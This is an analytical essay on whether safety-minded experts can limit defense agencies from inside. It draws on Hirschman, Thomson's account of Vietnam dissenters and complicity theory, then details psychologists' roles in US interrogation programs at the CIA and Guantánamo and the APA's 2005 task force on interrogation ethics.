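# Safety-minded researchers in defense work: does taking part let them set the limits?

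## The claim that insiders can set limits, and how to test it

Defense and intelligence agencies have long drawn on outside experts, including physicists, physicians, psychologists, anthropologists and, more recently, the researchers and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these experts worry about what an agency may do with their help, for instance that prisoners will suffer under interrogation or that a weapon will pick its targets with nobody checking. They can refuse the work, or take it and press for conditions from inside. The case for taking it often rests on the seat-at-the-table argument, which holds that experts who take part in an agency's work can restrain the agency more than experts who stay out.

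Two American professions faced this choice before AI companies did. Psychologists assisted in the interrogation of prisoners after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2005 their professional association defended their presence as a safeguard. A few years later, anthropologists had to decide whether to join the Human Terrain System, a US Army program that placed social scientists with combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan. Since 2018, AI companies and researchers have given similar reasons for working with the US Department of Defense. Critics have answered each time that insiders lend their skills and reputations to conduct they cannot change. Many officials think elected governments should decide how a country fights, and that neither professions nor suppliers have any business setting the limits.

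### Five steps, and how they fail

The seat-at-the-table argument has five steps, each depending on the one before. Experts gain access to an agency's work. Access gives them influence, because they know what the agency plans and can object in time. Their influence leads to a limit, meaning a rule about what the agency will not do. The limit changes what the agency does. Finally, that change outweighs the help and approval the experts give in return.

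Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. An adviser may attend meetings where nobody decides anything. A new rule may repeat an old one, or the people who are supposed to follow it may never read it. Even if a limit works, the experts may do more harm than good if their skill made the agency better at what they wanted to prevent.

Suppose a restaurant owner hires a food-safety consultant, who gets the cooks to throw out fish after two days instead of four. That is a constraint, meaning a limit that changes what the kitchen does compared with what it would have done without the consultant. The same rule would not be a constraint in a kitchen that already threw fish out after two days. Capture begins when the consultant comes to depend on the owner's fee and starts passing a kitchen that should fail, while the owner displays the certificate in the window. If the consultant refuses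 to sign, the owner may hire another who will, which is substitution. Agencies can treat experts and suppliers the same way.

### Leaving, speaking up and staying "effective"

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, a party or a government can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Refusing a defense contract is exit, and arguing over its terms from inside is voice. According to Hirschman, voice is more effective when the listener believes that the speaker might leave and would be missed. But when leaving is very easy, the people who would have complained loudest leave first, and the organization loses the critics it most needed.

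Loyalty to an organization slows exit, which gives voice time to work, but it can also trap people. Hirschman described officials who stay because they believe they are preventing something worse. That reason grows stronger as the policy gets worse, so they never find the right moment to resign. Anyone who relies on the seat-at-the-table argument has this problem unless they decide beforehand what would make them leave.

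In a later essay on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman judged that he had underrated voice. He had counted the time, effort and money that people spend trying to change an organization as a drawback of voice, and had treated exit as generally free. He now thought that in some situations the effort is itself a benefit, because people value speaking up for its own sake. This helps to explain why insiders keep arguing when the odds are poor, and it means they can leave a meeting satisfied even if it changed nothing. Hirschman had been optimistic about how organizations would respond to voice. *Listen Closely*, an appraisal of the book at fifty in Public Books, observes that he assumed governments and firms would heed what they heard.

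James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, saw the government listen to objections to the Vietnam War without acting on them. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) asked what had happened to the officials who doubted the war. He found that many of the real experts never reached the important meetings. As the war became more sensitive, senior generalists took over, and "can-do guys" replaced specialists who had grown pessimistic. Other doubters stayed in the meetings, where Thomson saw what he called the domestication of dissenters. His main example was George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, whose colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and occasionally asked him to make his case. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for the right side, the others felt that they had given the case against the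 war a full hearing, and the escalation continued.

Hirschman, drawing on Thomson's article, explained why this kind of dissent causes an administration so little trouble. A dissenter with an official role becomes predictable and, by agreeing to stay, gives up their strongest means of pressure, the threat to resign in protest.

Thomson's other idea is the "effectiveness" trap. Officials prize their effectiveness, a blend of training, style and connections that makes others listen to them. To protect it, they keep quiet on today's issue so that they will have influence on tomorrow's, when they face the same choice again. If they always keep quiet, they never use that influence. They also stay in their jobs because resigning would give up even the marginal chance of preventing "a few bad things".

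Meanwhile, the doubters helped defend the policy. Because they understood its critics, their superiors assigned them to calm those critics. One of Thomson's White House colleagues had worked on Indochina since 1954 and doubted the war, yet he spent about three quarters of his time on public relations, drafting replies to prominent opponents and receiving delegations of Quakers and clergymen. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to have a question mark added to the title.

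Insiders may fail to limit what the government does even when it takes their advice. If they argue for a lesser evil, the government may add it to the greater one. In late 1964 and early 1965, some State Department planners who opposed bombing North Vietnam proposed sending American ground troops to the South to gain leverage for early peace talks. Some military men who dreaded another land war in Asia pushed for bombing. By late 1965 the United States was doing both, and no talks were in sight.

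Thomson wrote as a participant, soon after leaving, and he could not know how the war would have gone without Ball. He conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier. His article therefore cannot settle whether the dissenters slowed the war, but it clearly distinguishes access from influence, since Ball had as much access as any dissenter could want.

### Taking part in a wrong in order to reduce it

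In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that people who help carry out a policy can be blamed for doing so even if they opposed it from within. They also reject the view that refusing to take part is always best. One of their main cases is the Rwandan refugee camps of 1994, where aid organizations could reach people in need only by working with the militias responsible for the genocide.

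Lepora and Goodin (2017), in a précis of *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. They require only that the person acts voluntarily and knows, or ought to know, that the act contributes and that the other party is doing wrong. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes things worse, but complicity does not require it. A psychologist who joins an abusive interrogation program in the hope of softening it can therefore be complicit in the abuse.

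A person found complicit has "a case to answer", in the book's phrase, and may have a good answer, because contributing to a wrong can be the best choice in a bad situation. Lepora and Goodin insist only that the wrong still be counted when the choice is judged. Hugo Slim, reviewing the book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, notes that some readers will find this too permissive. He also sees a practical use in the low threshold, because people who admit early that they have something to justify are less likely to continue until turning back is hard.

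How much blame attaches to the contribution is a separate matter. Lepora and Goodin make it depend on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for contributing, how much the act contributes, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The online summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets this out as a formula:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

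A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is not responsible in this sense, and so is not to blame. A willing helper who shares none of the robbers' aims still bears some blame, because part of the formula multiplies responsibility, badness and contribution.

The size of the contribution depends partly on what Lepora and Goodin call centrality, which is the proportion of the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by probability, in which this person's help is necessary. If a replacement is available, the proportion falls, but usually not to zero. When four bullets from a firing squad strike the heart together, no single marksman made the difference, but each might have if the other guns had jammed. Lepora and Goodin judge contributions by what people could expect beforehand, so each marksman's shot still counts.

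Lepora and Millum (2011), in *The Tortured Patient*, apply similar reasoning to doctors whom a torturing state asks for help, and give one of the best arguments for taking part. If a state is going to cut off a prisoner's limb as punishment whatever anyone says, the prisoner is better off with a surgeon and anesthesia than with the untrained official who would otherwise do it in the public square. The prisoner may also ask for the surgeon, which Lepora and Millum treat as a separate reason to help.

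They give equal attention to the information an expert provides. Suppose two psychologists examine a prisoner, knowing that the torturers will read the file. One records an anxiety disorder, the other an extreme fear of spiders. Both reports are accurate, but the second gives the torturers a specific fear to exploit. A doctor who agrees to attend a waterboarding session is complicit even if she never intervenes, because others can reasonably take her presence as endorsement.

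### An illustrative calculation

Blame is one question, and whether taking part leaves people better off is another. A simple sum keeps the elements of that second question apart:

Net effect = pB − (1 − s)A − V

Here p is the chance that the agency adopts a limit and keeps it, and B is the harm that the limit prevents. A is the harm that the experts' skill adds, s is the chance that a substitute would supply the same skill, and V is the harm that the experts' approval does. The experts are responsible only for skill the agency could not have found elsewhere, so A counts for less as s rises. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

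Let B = 10, A = 4 and V = 2. Suppose experts who already have access have a two-in-three chance of gaining real influence, then the same chance of turning that influence into a limit, and then the same chance that the agency keeps the limit. Even with these generous odds at each step, p is only about 0.3.

| Case | p | s | pB | (1 − s)A | V | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts are fairly hard to replace | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
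| Experts are easy to replace, same influence | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Experts are easy to replace and lose influence | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | −1.4 |

If p stays fixed, raising s from 0.5 to 0.9 turns a loss into a gain, which supports the familiar defense that someone else would do the work anyway. But p and s seldom change independently. An agency that can quickly replace its experts has little reason to accept their conditions, which is Hirschman's point about the threat of exit. If p falls to 0.14 as a result, the whole gain from easier replacement disappears, and at 0.1 taking part does more harm than it did before s rose.

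So people who say "someone else would do it anyway" weaken their own claim to influence. Both claims can still be true if their influence doesn't depend on being hard to replace. A city health inspector is easy to replace, but the law lets whoever holds the job close a kitchen. Experts with a comparable legal power, or with allies high in the agency, may have both a high p and a high s. Experts whose only leverage is their skill normally can't claim both.

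Approval is harder to replace than skill, because few people could lend a famous scientist's reputation even if many could do the same technical work. V can therefore stay at 2 when s reaches 1, and p must then still exceed 0.2 before taking part does any net good. The calculation also leaves out what a public refusal might achieve, such as prompting a legislature to act, and it assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as harm. An official who thinks the agency's conduct is lawful and necessary would set B at zero, or count the limit itself as a harm.

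### Five questions for each case

Nobody can measure p or B for a real agency with any precision. Letters, contracts, regulations and testimony can, however, answer five plainer questions.

1. Who wrote the limit? If the agency drafted it and the experts signed, their influence is in doubt from the start.
2. Did it exceed the agency's own rules? A promise to obey existing law and policy prevents nothing that those rules did not already forbid, so B is close to zero.
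3. Could the insiders see whether the agency complied? Secrecy can hide a breach even from people who work in the next room.
4. Could they act on a breach? They might have had the power to stop the work, report to someone independent, or leave at a real cost to the agency.
5. Did it last? A limit may not survive a change of commander, contract or government, or the first occasion on which it seriously gets in the way.

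## 2002 to 2004: psychologists inside the interrogation programs

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) turned to psychologists for help in getting prisoners to reveal plans for further attacks. Some psychologists designed harsh interrogation methods. Others wrote such methods down for their commanders but warned against them. One, who worked for criminal investigators, helped persuade the Pentagon to withdraw the harsh methods.

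The fullest public account of the military side is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008). Committee staff reviewed more than 200,000 pages of documents and interviewed over 70 people. According to the Levin Center's *Congress Investigates the Torture and Mistreatment of War Detainees* (2024), the inquiry began after photographs of abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq were published, and it lasted from 2004 to 2009. In *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2009), the committee's chairman, Carl Levin, presented the declassified text as a condemnation of senior officials who had tried to shift blame to low-ranking soldiers. The documents are good evidence of who asked for what and when, but the junior advisers' private intentions are less certain because the evidence for them is mostly what the advisers told investigators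 years later.

### From survival training to interrogation

The US military runs survival, evasion, resistance and escape (SERE) courses for personnel who might be captured. In the resistance phase, instructors play captors who ignore the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect prisoners of war. They strip students, hood them, disrupt their sleep and put them in painful positions. The Navy's school also used waterboarding, which makes a person feel that they are drowning. Some of the methods are based on those Chinese Communists used in the Korean War to extract false confessions.

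Psychologists in these schools protect the students by attending throughout and stepping in when someone is in trouble. Students volunteer, pass a medical and psychological screening, and can stop the pressure by saying a special phrase. The instructors are not usually trained interrogators, since their job is to teach people to withhold reliable information.

In February 2002 President George W. Bush decided that the Geneva Conventions' minimum standards of humane treatment did not cover al Qaeda or Taliban prisoners, though he told the armed forces to treat them humanely as a matter of policy. That July the office of the Pentagon's general counsel asked the agency that oversees SERE training for information on the training's methods. Richard Shiffrin, the lawyer who made the request, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that one purpose was to "reverse engineer" them. The agency sent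 a list of the methods and a psychologist's memo on the training's long-term effects on students, who were screened volunteers. Jay Bybee, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, said he used such an assessment in a legal opinion on what the CIA could do to captives.

Bybee signed another opinion the same day, August 1, 2002, on what counts as torture under federal law. He concluded that an interrogator who honestly believed a method would cause no severe pain or lasting mental harm lacked the intent that the crime requires. Consulting experts was one way to show honest belief. A psychologist who raised no objection could therefore help protect an interrogator from prosecution, while a written warning from the psychologist could weaken that protection.

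### Mitchell, Jessen and the CIA's medical office

The CIA first used the techniques on Abu Zubaydah, whom it held in Thailand after his capture in Pakistan in March 2002. Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agents questioned him first, and he appeared to be cooperating. The CIA nevertheless hired James Mitchell, a psychologist with a background in SERE training, to advise on overcoming Abu Zubaydah's resistance. In July, Mitchell proposed twelve techniques from that training. CIA headquarters approved ten in August, including waterboarding, on condition that a competent person evaluated the prisoner's medical and psychological state. Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, until recently the senior psychologist at the Pentagon's SERE agency, then used the techniques on Abu Zubaydah every day for about three weeks.

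The two men formed a company, which the CIA hired to conduct interrogations, judge whether prisoners were fit for them, and assess how well the techniques worked. The same people could therefore do all three. Mitchell later said that neither of them had judged the fitness of a prisoner he then interrogated, and that they had planned to pay an independent researcher to study effectiveness, but the contract ended first. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which published a summary of its investigation in 2014, found evidence that they had mixed the roles. One example involved Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September 11 attacks, whom interrogators waterboarded at least 183 times. In 2003, the CIA sent the two men to a secret site both to interrogate him and to assess his psychological stability.

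A psychologist in the CIA's Office of Medical Services objected to Mitchell and Jessen both interrogating prisoners and assessing them, and wrote that no professional in the field would trust their assessments of people they had interrogated with these techniques. The agency changed its policy in May 2004, and from then on the two men only interrogated. The objection may have contributed to the change, but the new policy covered who assessed prisoners and did not change the interrogation techniques.

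According to Mitchell, at least one medical professional attended every interrogation he oversaw for the CIA. Their presence did not keep interrogators within the approved limits. The CIA's inspector general found in 2004 that interrogators had used waterboarding differently from the way the Justice Department had approved it, with large volumes of water and many repetitions. A doctor or psychologist in the room may still have prevented a death. But when the Office of Legal Counsel again found the techniques lawful in 2005, it cited medical monitoring as one of the safeguards. The endorsement that Lepora and Millum see in a doctor's presence thus became part of the legal case, and more careful monitoring made that case stronger.

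### The consultation team at Guantánamo

At Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba where the Pentagon held several hundred prisoners, psychologists had less say over their role. Michael Gelles, chief psychologist of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, had come up with the idea of a behavioral science consultation team and set one up to help investigators understand the people they hoped to charge with crimes. The base's interrogation command, under Major General Michael Dunlavey, gave the same name to a team whose job was to help interrogators break through prisoners' defenses.

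Paul Burney, a psychiatrist, and John Leso, a psychologist, both Army majors, arrived in the summer of 2002 with a psychiatric technician. They expected to treat soldiers suffering from stress. Burney told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the interrogation command instead "hijacked" them to fill empty positions on its roster, and that nobody really knew what they were supposed to do. Neither man had training in interrogation. Under draft procedures from that November, the team would study prisoners' files, watch interrogations and suggest strategies, but would not give prisoners medical treatment. Albert Shimkus, who commanded the base hospital, later said that several team members had asked him for credentials to work as health care providers and that he had refused.

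The team asked for help from Lieutenant Colonel Morgan Banks, the Army's senior SERE psychologist, who arranged a training session at Fort Bragg in September. Burney remembered the instructors stressing that harsh interrogation produces unreliable information, and also describing how to use cold, isolation and a person's fears. The intelligence director at Guantánamo, Lieutenant Colonel Jerald Phifer, had approved the trip because he expected the team to bring back techniques. Joseph Witsch, who led the instructors, came away worried and advised his agency to stay out of operations at Guantánamo because it had no experience handling real prisoners.

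By then the command was under pressure to produce intelligence. Burney told Army investigators that much of the work went into looking for a link between al Qaeda and Iraq, and that demand for tougher measures grew when they didn't find one. Other staff remembered the general pressure but not an aim of linking al Qaeda to Iraq.

### What happened to the warnings

Phifer, who said Dunlavey was pressing him for new techniques, asked the team to draft a policy. Burney and Leso wrote it in an evening and dated it October 2, 2002. Burney later said a memo without coercive techniques "wasn't going to go very far". They drew some methods from the Fort Bragg training, made others up, and sorted them all into three categories, ranging from incentives and mild pressure to isolation, 20-hour interrogations, withholding food and exposure to cold.

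In the same memo, they argued against much of what they had listed. They wrote that building rapport was the most effective approach, and that physical or other adverse treatment was likely to produce inaccurate information and increase resistance. They also warned that harm might appear months or years later, and that nobody could know in advance whether a given technique would do irreversible damage.

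Staff met that day to discuss the memo with Jonathan Fredman, a CIA lawyer. According to the minutes, which paraphrase the speakers, the team's briefer called methods based on fear unreliable but described sleep deprivation and isolation as "extremely effective". Phifer answered that harsh techniques used on American service members had worked. Burney and Leso had written that nobody could rule out lasting harm. Fredman said the techniques under discussion had not been proved to cause permanent damage, which he thought cast some doubt on the team's warning.

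Banks praised the memo and strongly recommended against using physical pressures, but he later explained that he counted only a few of the listed techniques as physical. Burney and Leso could have read his reply as approval of the rest.

On October 11, Dunlavey asked his superiors for permission to use three categories of techniques. Phifer had based the request largely on the team's memo and added waterboarding, which the team had not proposed. Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver, the base's senior military lawyer, wrote a legal brief to accompany it. She found the techniques lawful on the assumption that there was no evidence they would cause lasting mental harm. The team had warned of such harm nine days earlier, in a memo that Beaver had called a meeting to discuss. She told the committee that she had done no research on the point, had asked more senior lawyers for help and had expected them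 to review her work. Her brief left out the team's warnings but kept its supervision as a safeguard, recommending a behavioral science review before any of the harsher interrogations.

Other insiders with more authority then objected. In early November, all four military services raised legal concerns and called for a fuller review. Captain Jane Dalton, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, began one. She said the chairman told her to stop because William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, wanted it ended. The chairman and Haynes did not remember this but did not dispute her account. On December 2, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved fifteen of the eighteen techniques.

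General James Hill, who oversaw Guantánamo from the regional command, wrote that some prisoners had resisted every current method. He wanted as many options as possible, though he had doubts about the harshest category of proposed methods and asked for lawyers to review it. Haynes recalled that the Pentagon's leaders thought the decision was taking too long.

Interrogators had already begun using harsh methods on Mohammed al-Qahtani, who they suspected was meant to join the September 11 hijackers. Members of the team attended the sessions, and a log shows that Leso recommended a swivel chair to keep al-Qahtani awake and stop him from staring at one spot. Burney said that a dog came into the room about half a dozen times, but no one else the Senate Armed Services Committee interviewed reported this.

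Larry James, the Army psychologist who replaced Leso in January 2003, defended him, saying that Leso was young, had no legal authority to stop an interrogation directed by a high-ranking officer, and had convinced the commanders that rapport worked better than abuse. The point about authority is persuasive, but the claim that Leso influenced the commanders is weaker because James was also vouching for his own period at the base. That spring, during an inquiry into interrogators who had forced prisoners to exercise, a member of the consultation team was among those who considered the technique appropriate and common practice.

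### Gelles, Mora and the January withdrawal

Gelles, who would join the psychologists' association's task force on interrogation in 2005, shared Burney and Leso's view of harsh methods. He worked with a Pentagon task force of criminal investigators building cases against the prisoners. On November 22, 2002, he reviewed the plan for al-Qahtani and wrote that force might only strengthen the prisoner's resistance. He added that if he had to appear as an expert before a military tribunal, he would probably testify against the plan. Major General Geoffrey Miller, who had replaced Dunlavey, went ahead with the plan the next day.

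The commander did not follow the advice in Gelles's review, but Gelles's director, David Brant, took the investigators' concerns to Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel. On December 18, Gelles showed Mora extracts from interrogation logs. Mora then read Rumsfeld's authorization and Beaver's brief, got permission from the Secretary of the Navy to raise the matter, and met with Haynes, whom he told that some of the techniques could amount to torture. He left the meeting confident that Rumsfeld would suspend them.

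In early January 2003, Mora learned that nothing had changed. He went back to Haynes and warned him that the policy could threaten Rumsfeld's position and even damage the presidency. On January 15, he sent Haynes an unsigned memo calling most of the harsher techniques cruel and unusual treatment at least, and torture at worst. He said he would sign it that afternoon unless he heard that the techniques were being suspended. Haynes called later that day to say that Rumsfeld had suspended them, and interrogators at Guantánamo stopped using them on al-Qahtani.

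Mora probably at least forced the decision, given its timing and the deadline attached to his memo. Haynes had already told him that Rumsfeld was considering a withdrawal, and lawyers at the Justice Department and the White House were also raising concerns. But the commanders wanted the interrogation to continue. Hill said that Rumsfeld had phoned him a few days earlier to ask whether it should. Hill consulted Miller and recommended continuing, and Rumsfeld agreed, then changed his mind.

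Mora only wanted the Pentagon to return to standards it had long accepted. His demand still meets the definition of a constraint, because Rumsfeld had set those standards aside and the objection changed what interrogators did that day. By then, al-Qahtani had undergone more than seven weeks of the treatment.

### What the Pentagon restored

On the day he withdrew the techniques, Rumsfeld ordered a working group of military and civilian officials to review interrogation policy. Mora and other critics were members, but Haynes directed the group to follow a legal opinion from John Yoo of the Office of Legal Counsel. Dalton recalled that members could not argue against the opinion. Yoo held that in wartime the president alone decides what methods to use against the enemy. This is an extreme version of the view that elected leaders should set the limits, because it excludes Congress, which is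 also elected.

The services' senior lawyers protested in writing that the techniques could expose interrogators to prosecution and captured Americans to similar treatment. The final report, dated April 4, 2003, nevertheless endorsed 35 techniques. Pentagon lawyers did not send it to the working group's members, and Mora learned of it almost a year later from a televised hearing.

Rumsfeld approved a shorter list of 24 techniques on April 16. It omitted stress positions, removal of clothing and the use of dogs, so the written policy kept some of the limits Mora had won. But Rumsfeld invited commanders to request additional techniques when a particular prisoner required them, and they soon did. Staff at Guantánamo had already written a plan for another prisoner, Mohamedou Ould Slahi, by January 16, the day after the withdrawal. It copied much of al-Qahtani's interrogation. They began using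 some of the plan's methods in July, and Rumsfeld approved sleep deprivation and loud sound for Slahi in August.

In October an interrogator emailed Diane Zierhoffer, a psychologist on the consultation team, to say that Slahi was hearing voices. Zierhoffer replied that sensory deprivation can cause hallucinations, "usually visual rather than auditory". In the part of the exchange that the Senate Armed Services Committee published, she acts as a technical adviser to the interrogation, explaining the harm without suggesting a change to his conditions.

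Rumsfeld's withdrawal also applied only to Guantánamo. A copy of his December memo had already reached Afghanistan, where it influenced local rules. Special operations forces later took versions of those rules to Iraq. In September 2003 the American commander in Iraq authorized stress positions and military dogs, but he dropped many of the harsher techniques a month later after lawyers objected.

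### Agents who kept away

FBI agents had objected to the methods from the start. Those who witnessed Abu Zubaydah's interrogation called them "borderline torture", and the director, Robert Mueller, ordered agents not to join interrogations that used techniques forbidden in domestic cases. At Guantánamo, agents argued for a plan based on rapport and wrote to Miller that his methods might be illegal. When he went ahead, a senior FBI lawyer, Marion Bowman, advised the bureau to "stand well clear". The Pentagon's criminal investigators gave their people similar orders.

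The interrogations continued after they left, because military interrogators were ready to proceed without them. Miller told the investigators' commander that if they stayed out, they would lose access to what the interrogations produced. At the October meeting, Fredman had said that the FBI pulled its people out when the CIA wanted to use more aggressive techniques, and that those techniques then proved very helpful. For officials who believed this, the critics' departure removed an obstacle to using such techniques.

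Refusing to take part protected the FBI agents from complicity, and their memos became evidence for later investigators. A refusal could also create problems for the government later. Stuart Couch, a military prosecutor assigned to Slahi's case, withdrew after learning how interrogators had treated Slahi. The FBI's position was not purely humanitarian, however. Mark Fallon, deputy commander of the Pentagon's investigators, said the bureau proposed sending al-Qahtani to a third country, a plan his own staff opposed as possibly unlawful.

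### Why Gelles got further

| Insiders | Answered to | Job | Written record | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burney and Leso | Guantánamo's interrogation command | Help interrogators overcome resistance | Techniques and warnings in one memo | Beaver and Fredman, who found the techniques lawful |
| Gelles | Navy investigators | Support criminal cases | A separate review opposing the plan | Mora, who took up the case |
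| FBI agents at Guantánamo | The FBI | Gather intelligence and evidence for trials | Memos opposing the plan and an alternative to it | FBI lawyers, who contacted the Pentagon's |
| CIA medical office | The CIA | Monitor prisoners' health | An objection to Mitchell and Jessen's double role | Justice Department lawyers, who cited the monitoring |

Gelles's advice had more effect than the consultation team's, partly because of his job. Expertise does not explain the difference, since their professional advice was nearly the same. Gelles worked with criminal investigators, who had a practical reason to oppose coercion because coerced statements can ruin a prosecution, but Burney and Leso's commander wanted techniques and judged their work by whether it supplied them. Burney and Leso also put their objections in the same document as their proposals, so Phifer could use the proposals and leave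 out the objections, which nobody could do with Gelles's review.

The FBI agents had an outside employer, a written record and their own lawyers, yet they achieved less than Mora. Their complaints stalled among officials below the top, and Mueller said he did not hear of the bureau's concerns about the Pentagon's methods until May 2004. Mora was a senior Pentagon lawyer who could reach Rumsfeld's own lawyer and had the Secretary of the Navy's permission to press the matter. A psychologist supplied the facts, but the pressure came from Mora, who set a time at which his objection would become a signed record. The Pentagon's leaders had reason to fear that record, so they could not stay silent.

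## 2005: how the psychologists' association wrote its interrogation guidelines

Mora, Gelles and the FBI agents objected out of public view. In 2004 the question of what psychologists should do in interrogations reached their professional body, the American Psychological Association (APA). The APA had its own ethics code and could discipline members who broke it, so a clear rule could have given a psychologist at Guantánamo grounds to refuse a commander's request. In July 2005 the APA adopted twelve guidelines, which allowed psychologists to advise interrogators. The ten psychologists on its Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security (PENS) had agreed on them in three days.

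Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, whom the APA had hired, used emails, handwritten notes and interviews to reconstruct how the association wrote its guidelines. Their *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (2015) is usually called the Hoffman report. It is most reliable on who wrote what and when, because the emails survive. Its conclusions about motive are partly inference, and people it names dispute them.

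### A newspaper report and an awkward question

The APA already knew that some psychologists were uneasy. In March 2004 Kirk Hubbard, a senior CIA psychologist, emailed APA staff to say that he and a colleague feared psychologists were assisting interrogations in ways that broke the ethics code. In July the APA met privately with psychologists and psychiatrists from the CIA, the Pentagon, the FBI and universities. At that meeting, which led to little, Hubbard argued instead that the APA had written its code for the treatment of patients and should not apply it to national security work.

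On November 30, 2004, the *New York Times* reported on a confidential Red Cross document that called some of the treatment at Guantánamo "tantamount to torture". According to the article, the consultation teams had passed information about prisoners' mental health and vulnerabilities to interrogators.

That afternoon, APA staff discussed how to respond. Nathalie Gilfoyle, the general counsel, asked whether psychologists could ethically help find ways, short of torture, of "breaking down" a prisoner. She thought the answer was probably yes, but worried that saying so could produce a disastrous sound bite. Stephen Behnke, the ethics director, recommended avoiding yes-or-no answers. The APA could say that it had few facts, that some of the research was classified, and that any ethical judgment depended on the context.

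All of that was true, but it could justify saying nothing for as long as the program stayed secret. In January, Gerald Koocher, the APA's president-elect, suggested repeating the same statement until evidence of anything became public "in 2055".

Some members wanted more, and the APA's peace psychology division planned to raise the matter in February at the Council of Representatives, the large elected body that normally sets APA policy. Koocher suggested a task force instead. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that he was reacting partly to the threat of a resolution that would have hurt military and intelligence psychologists. In December the board of directors tentatively agreed to pay for the task force.

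### Choosing the members

By mid-January, APA staff had a list of ten preferred members. Five had no military or government ties, four worked for the military, and one was a civilian who had trained military and FBI staff.

Russ Newman, who ran the APA's most powerful department, had meanwhile begun talking to Morgan Banks, the Army psychologist who had praised Burney and Leso's memo in 2002 while advising against physical pressure. Newman's wife, Debra Dunivin, was then the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo. The APA was about to decide whether her work was ethical, and Newman was taking part in the discussions. When a colleague, Geoffrey Mumford, delicately raised this in January, the deputy chief executive, Michael Honaker, replied that the APA did not need to know what employees' spouses did. Honaker later said he had been referring to a different discussion. Newman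 stayed involved, and the APA did not disclose the conflict of interest.

Banks saw the proposal for the task force before the board voted on it, and sent written comments. Hoffman and colleagues inferred that Newman was the go-between, and Newman agreed that this was a reasonable assumption. Banks was wary of applying "do no harm" too broadly, because it could affect psychologists who work for prisons and police departments, and even those who help soldiers to fight better. An early draft of the proposal included a difficult question about how the profession's ethics would be affected if "coercive techniques" turned out to be effective. After Newman suggested a different word, the final version referred to "various investigative techniques" instead.

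The board approved the task force in February but set aside the staff's list and invited nominations. Of the 111 nominees, 77 had little or no connection with the military or government. Dunivin, back from Guantánamo for a council meeting, told Behnke and Ronald Levant, the APA's president, that they had to include Banks. The day before the selection meeting, she sent Behnke a letter naming nine people, including herself. At the meeting, the selectors had only her letter and a thick binder on all the nominees. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that the APA had privately consulted anyone else outside the organization in this way.

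On March 18 Levant, Koocher, Behnke and a board member, Barry Anton, chose the ten members.

| Member | Position in 2005 |
|---|---|
| Morgan Banks | Senior psychologist, Army Special Operations Command |
| Robert Fein | Forensic psychologist and consultant to a Pentagon counterintelligence unit |
| Michael Gelles | Chief psychologist, Naval Criminal Investigative Service |
| Larry James | Army psychologist, formerly on the Guantánamo consultation team |
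| Bryce Lefever | Navy psychologist and former SERE instructor |
| Scott Shumate | Head of behavioral science in the same unit as Fein, formerly at the CIA |
| Jean Maria Arrigo | Social psychologist who recorded oral histories of intelligence work |
| Nina Thomas | Clinical psychologist, New York University |
| Michael Wessells | Columbia University specialist in protecting children in war zones |
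| Olivia Moorehead-Slaughter | Vice-chair of the APA's ethics committee; chair of the task force, without a vote |

Six of the nine voting members worked for the Pentagon, and Dunivin's letter had named four of them. Banks did not belong to the APA, having resigned in 1996 over its ban on military advertising. Koocher at first objected that someone not accountable to the ethics code should not help interpret it, but he changed his mind and offered to pay Banks's dues.

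There were good reasons to include military psychologists. When a member complained about the balance, Behnke replied that the group needed people who knew what psychologists did in these settings, just as a group revising standards for educational tests would need school psychologists. Koocher later said he had wanted Gelles and James because they were the most likely to know about abuses, and Gelles's record at Guantánamo supports that choice. But neither reason explains why military psychologists needed a majority, and none of the selectors could remember why they had given the tenth place to another one. Some APA officials have since argued that the numbers did not matter because the group worked by consensus, but Behnke told the people he invited that they must be able to vote.

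### A formula from Guantánamo

The members began discussing the subject by email in April. Moorehead-Slaughter, the chair, proposed topics and summarized the discussion, but Behnke wrote nearly all of her messages, as both later confirmed.

In May, Banks told the group that he judged a psychologist's role in an interrogation by asking whether it was "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". He and Dunivin had put this formula in an Army policy they had begun drafting at Guantánamo the previous fall. The Guantánamo command had already adopted the formula in a December 2004 memo describing the consultation team's job. In June, Moorehead-Slaughter recommended it to the task force in a message that Behnke had written. According to computer records, Banks finished editing a document with some of the same arguments only minutes before Behnke sent her the draft.

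Each word of this strict-sounding formula left a lot open. "Legal" meant American law as the administration's lawyers then interpreted it. "Safe" depended on who was judging, and Banks thought some stress positions, such as the push-up position, were safe. "Effective" meant that psychologists should help the interrogation succeed. Telling psychologists to be "ethical" in a document about ethics gave them no new information.

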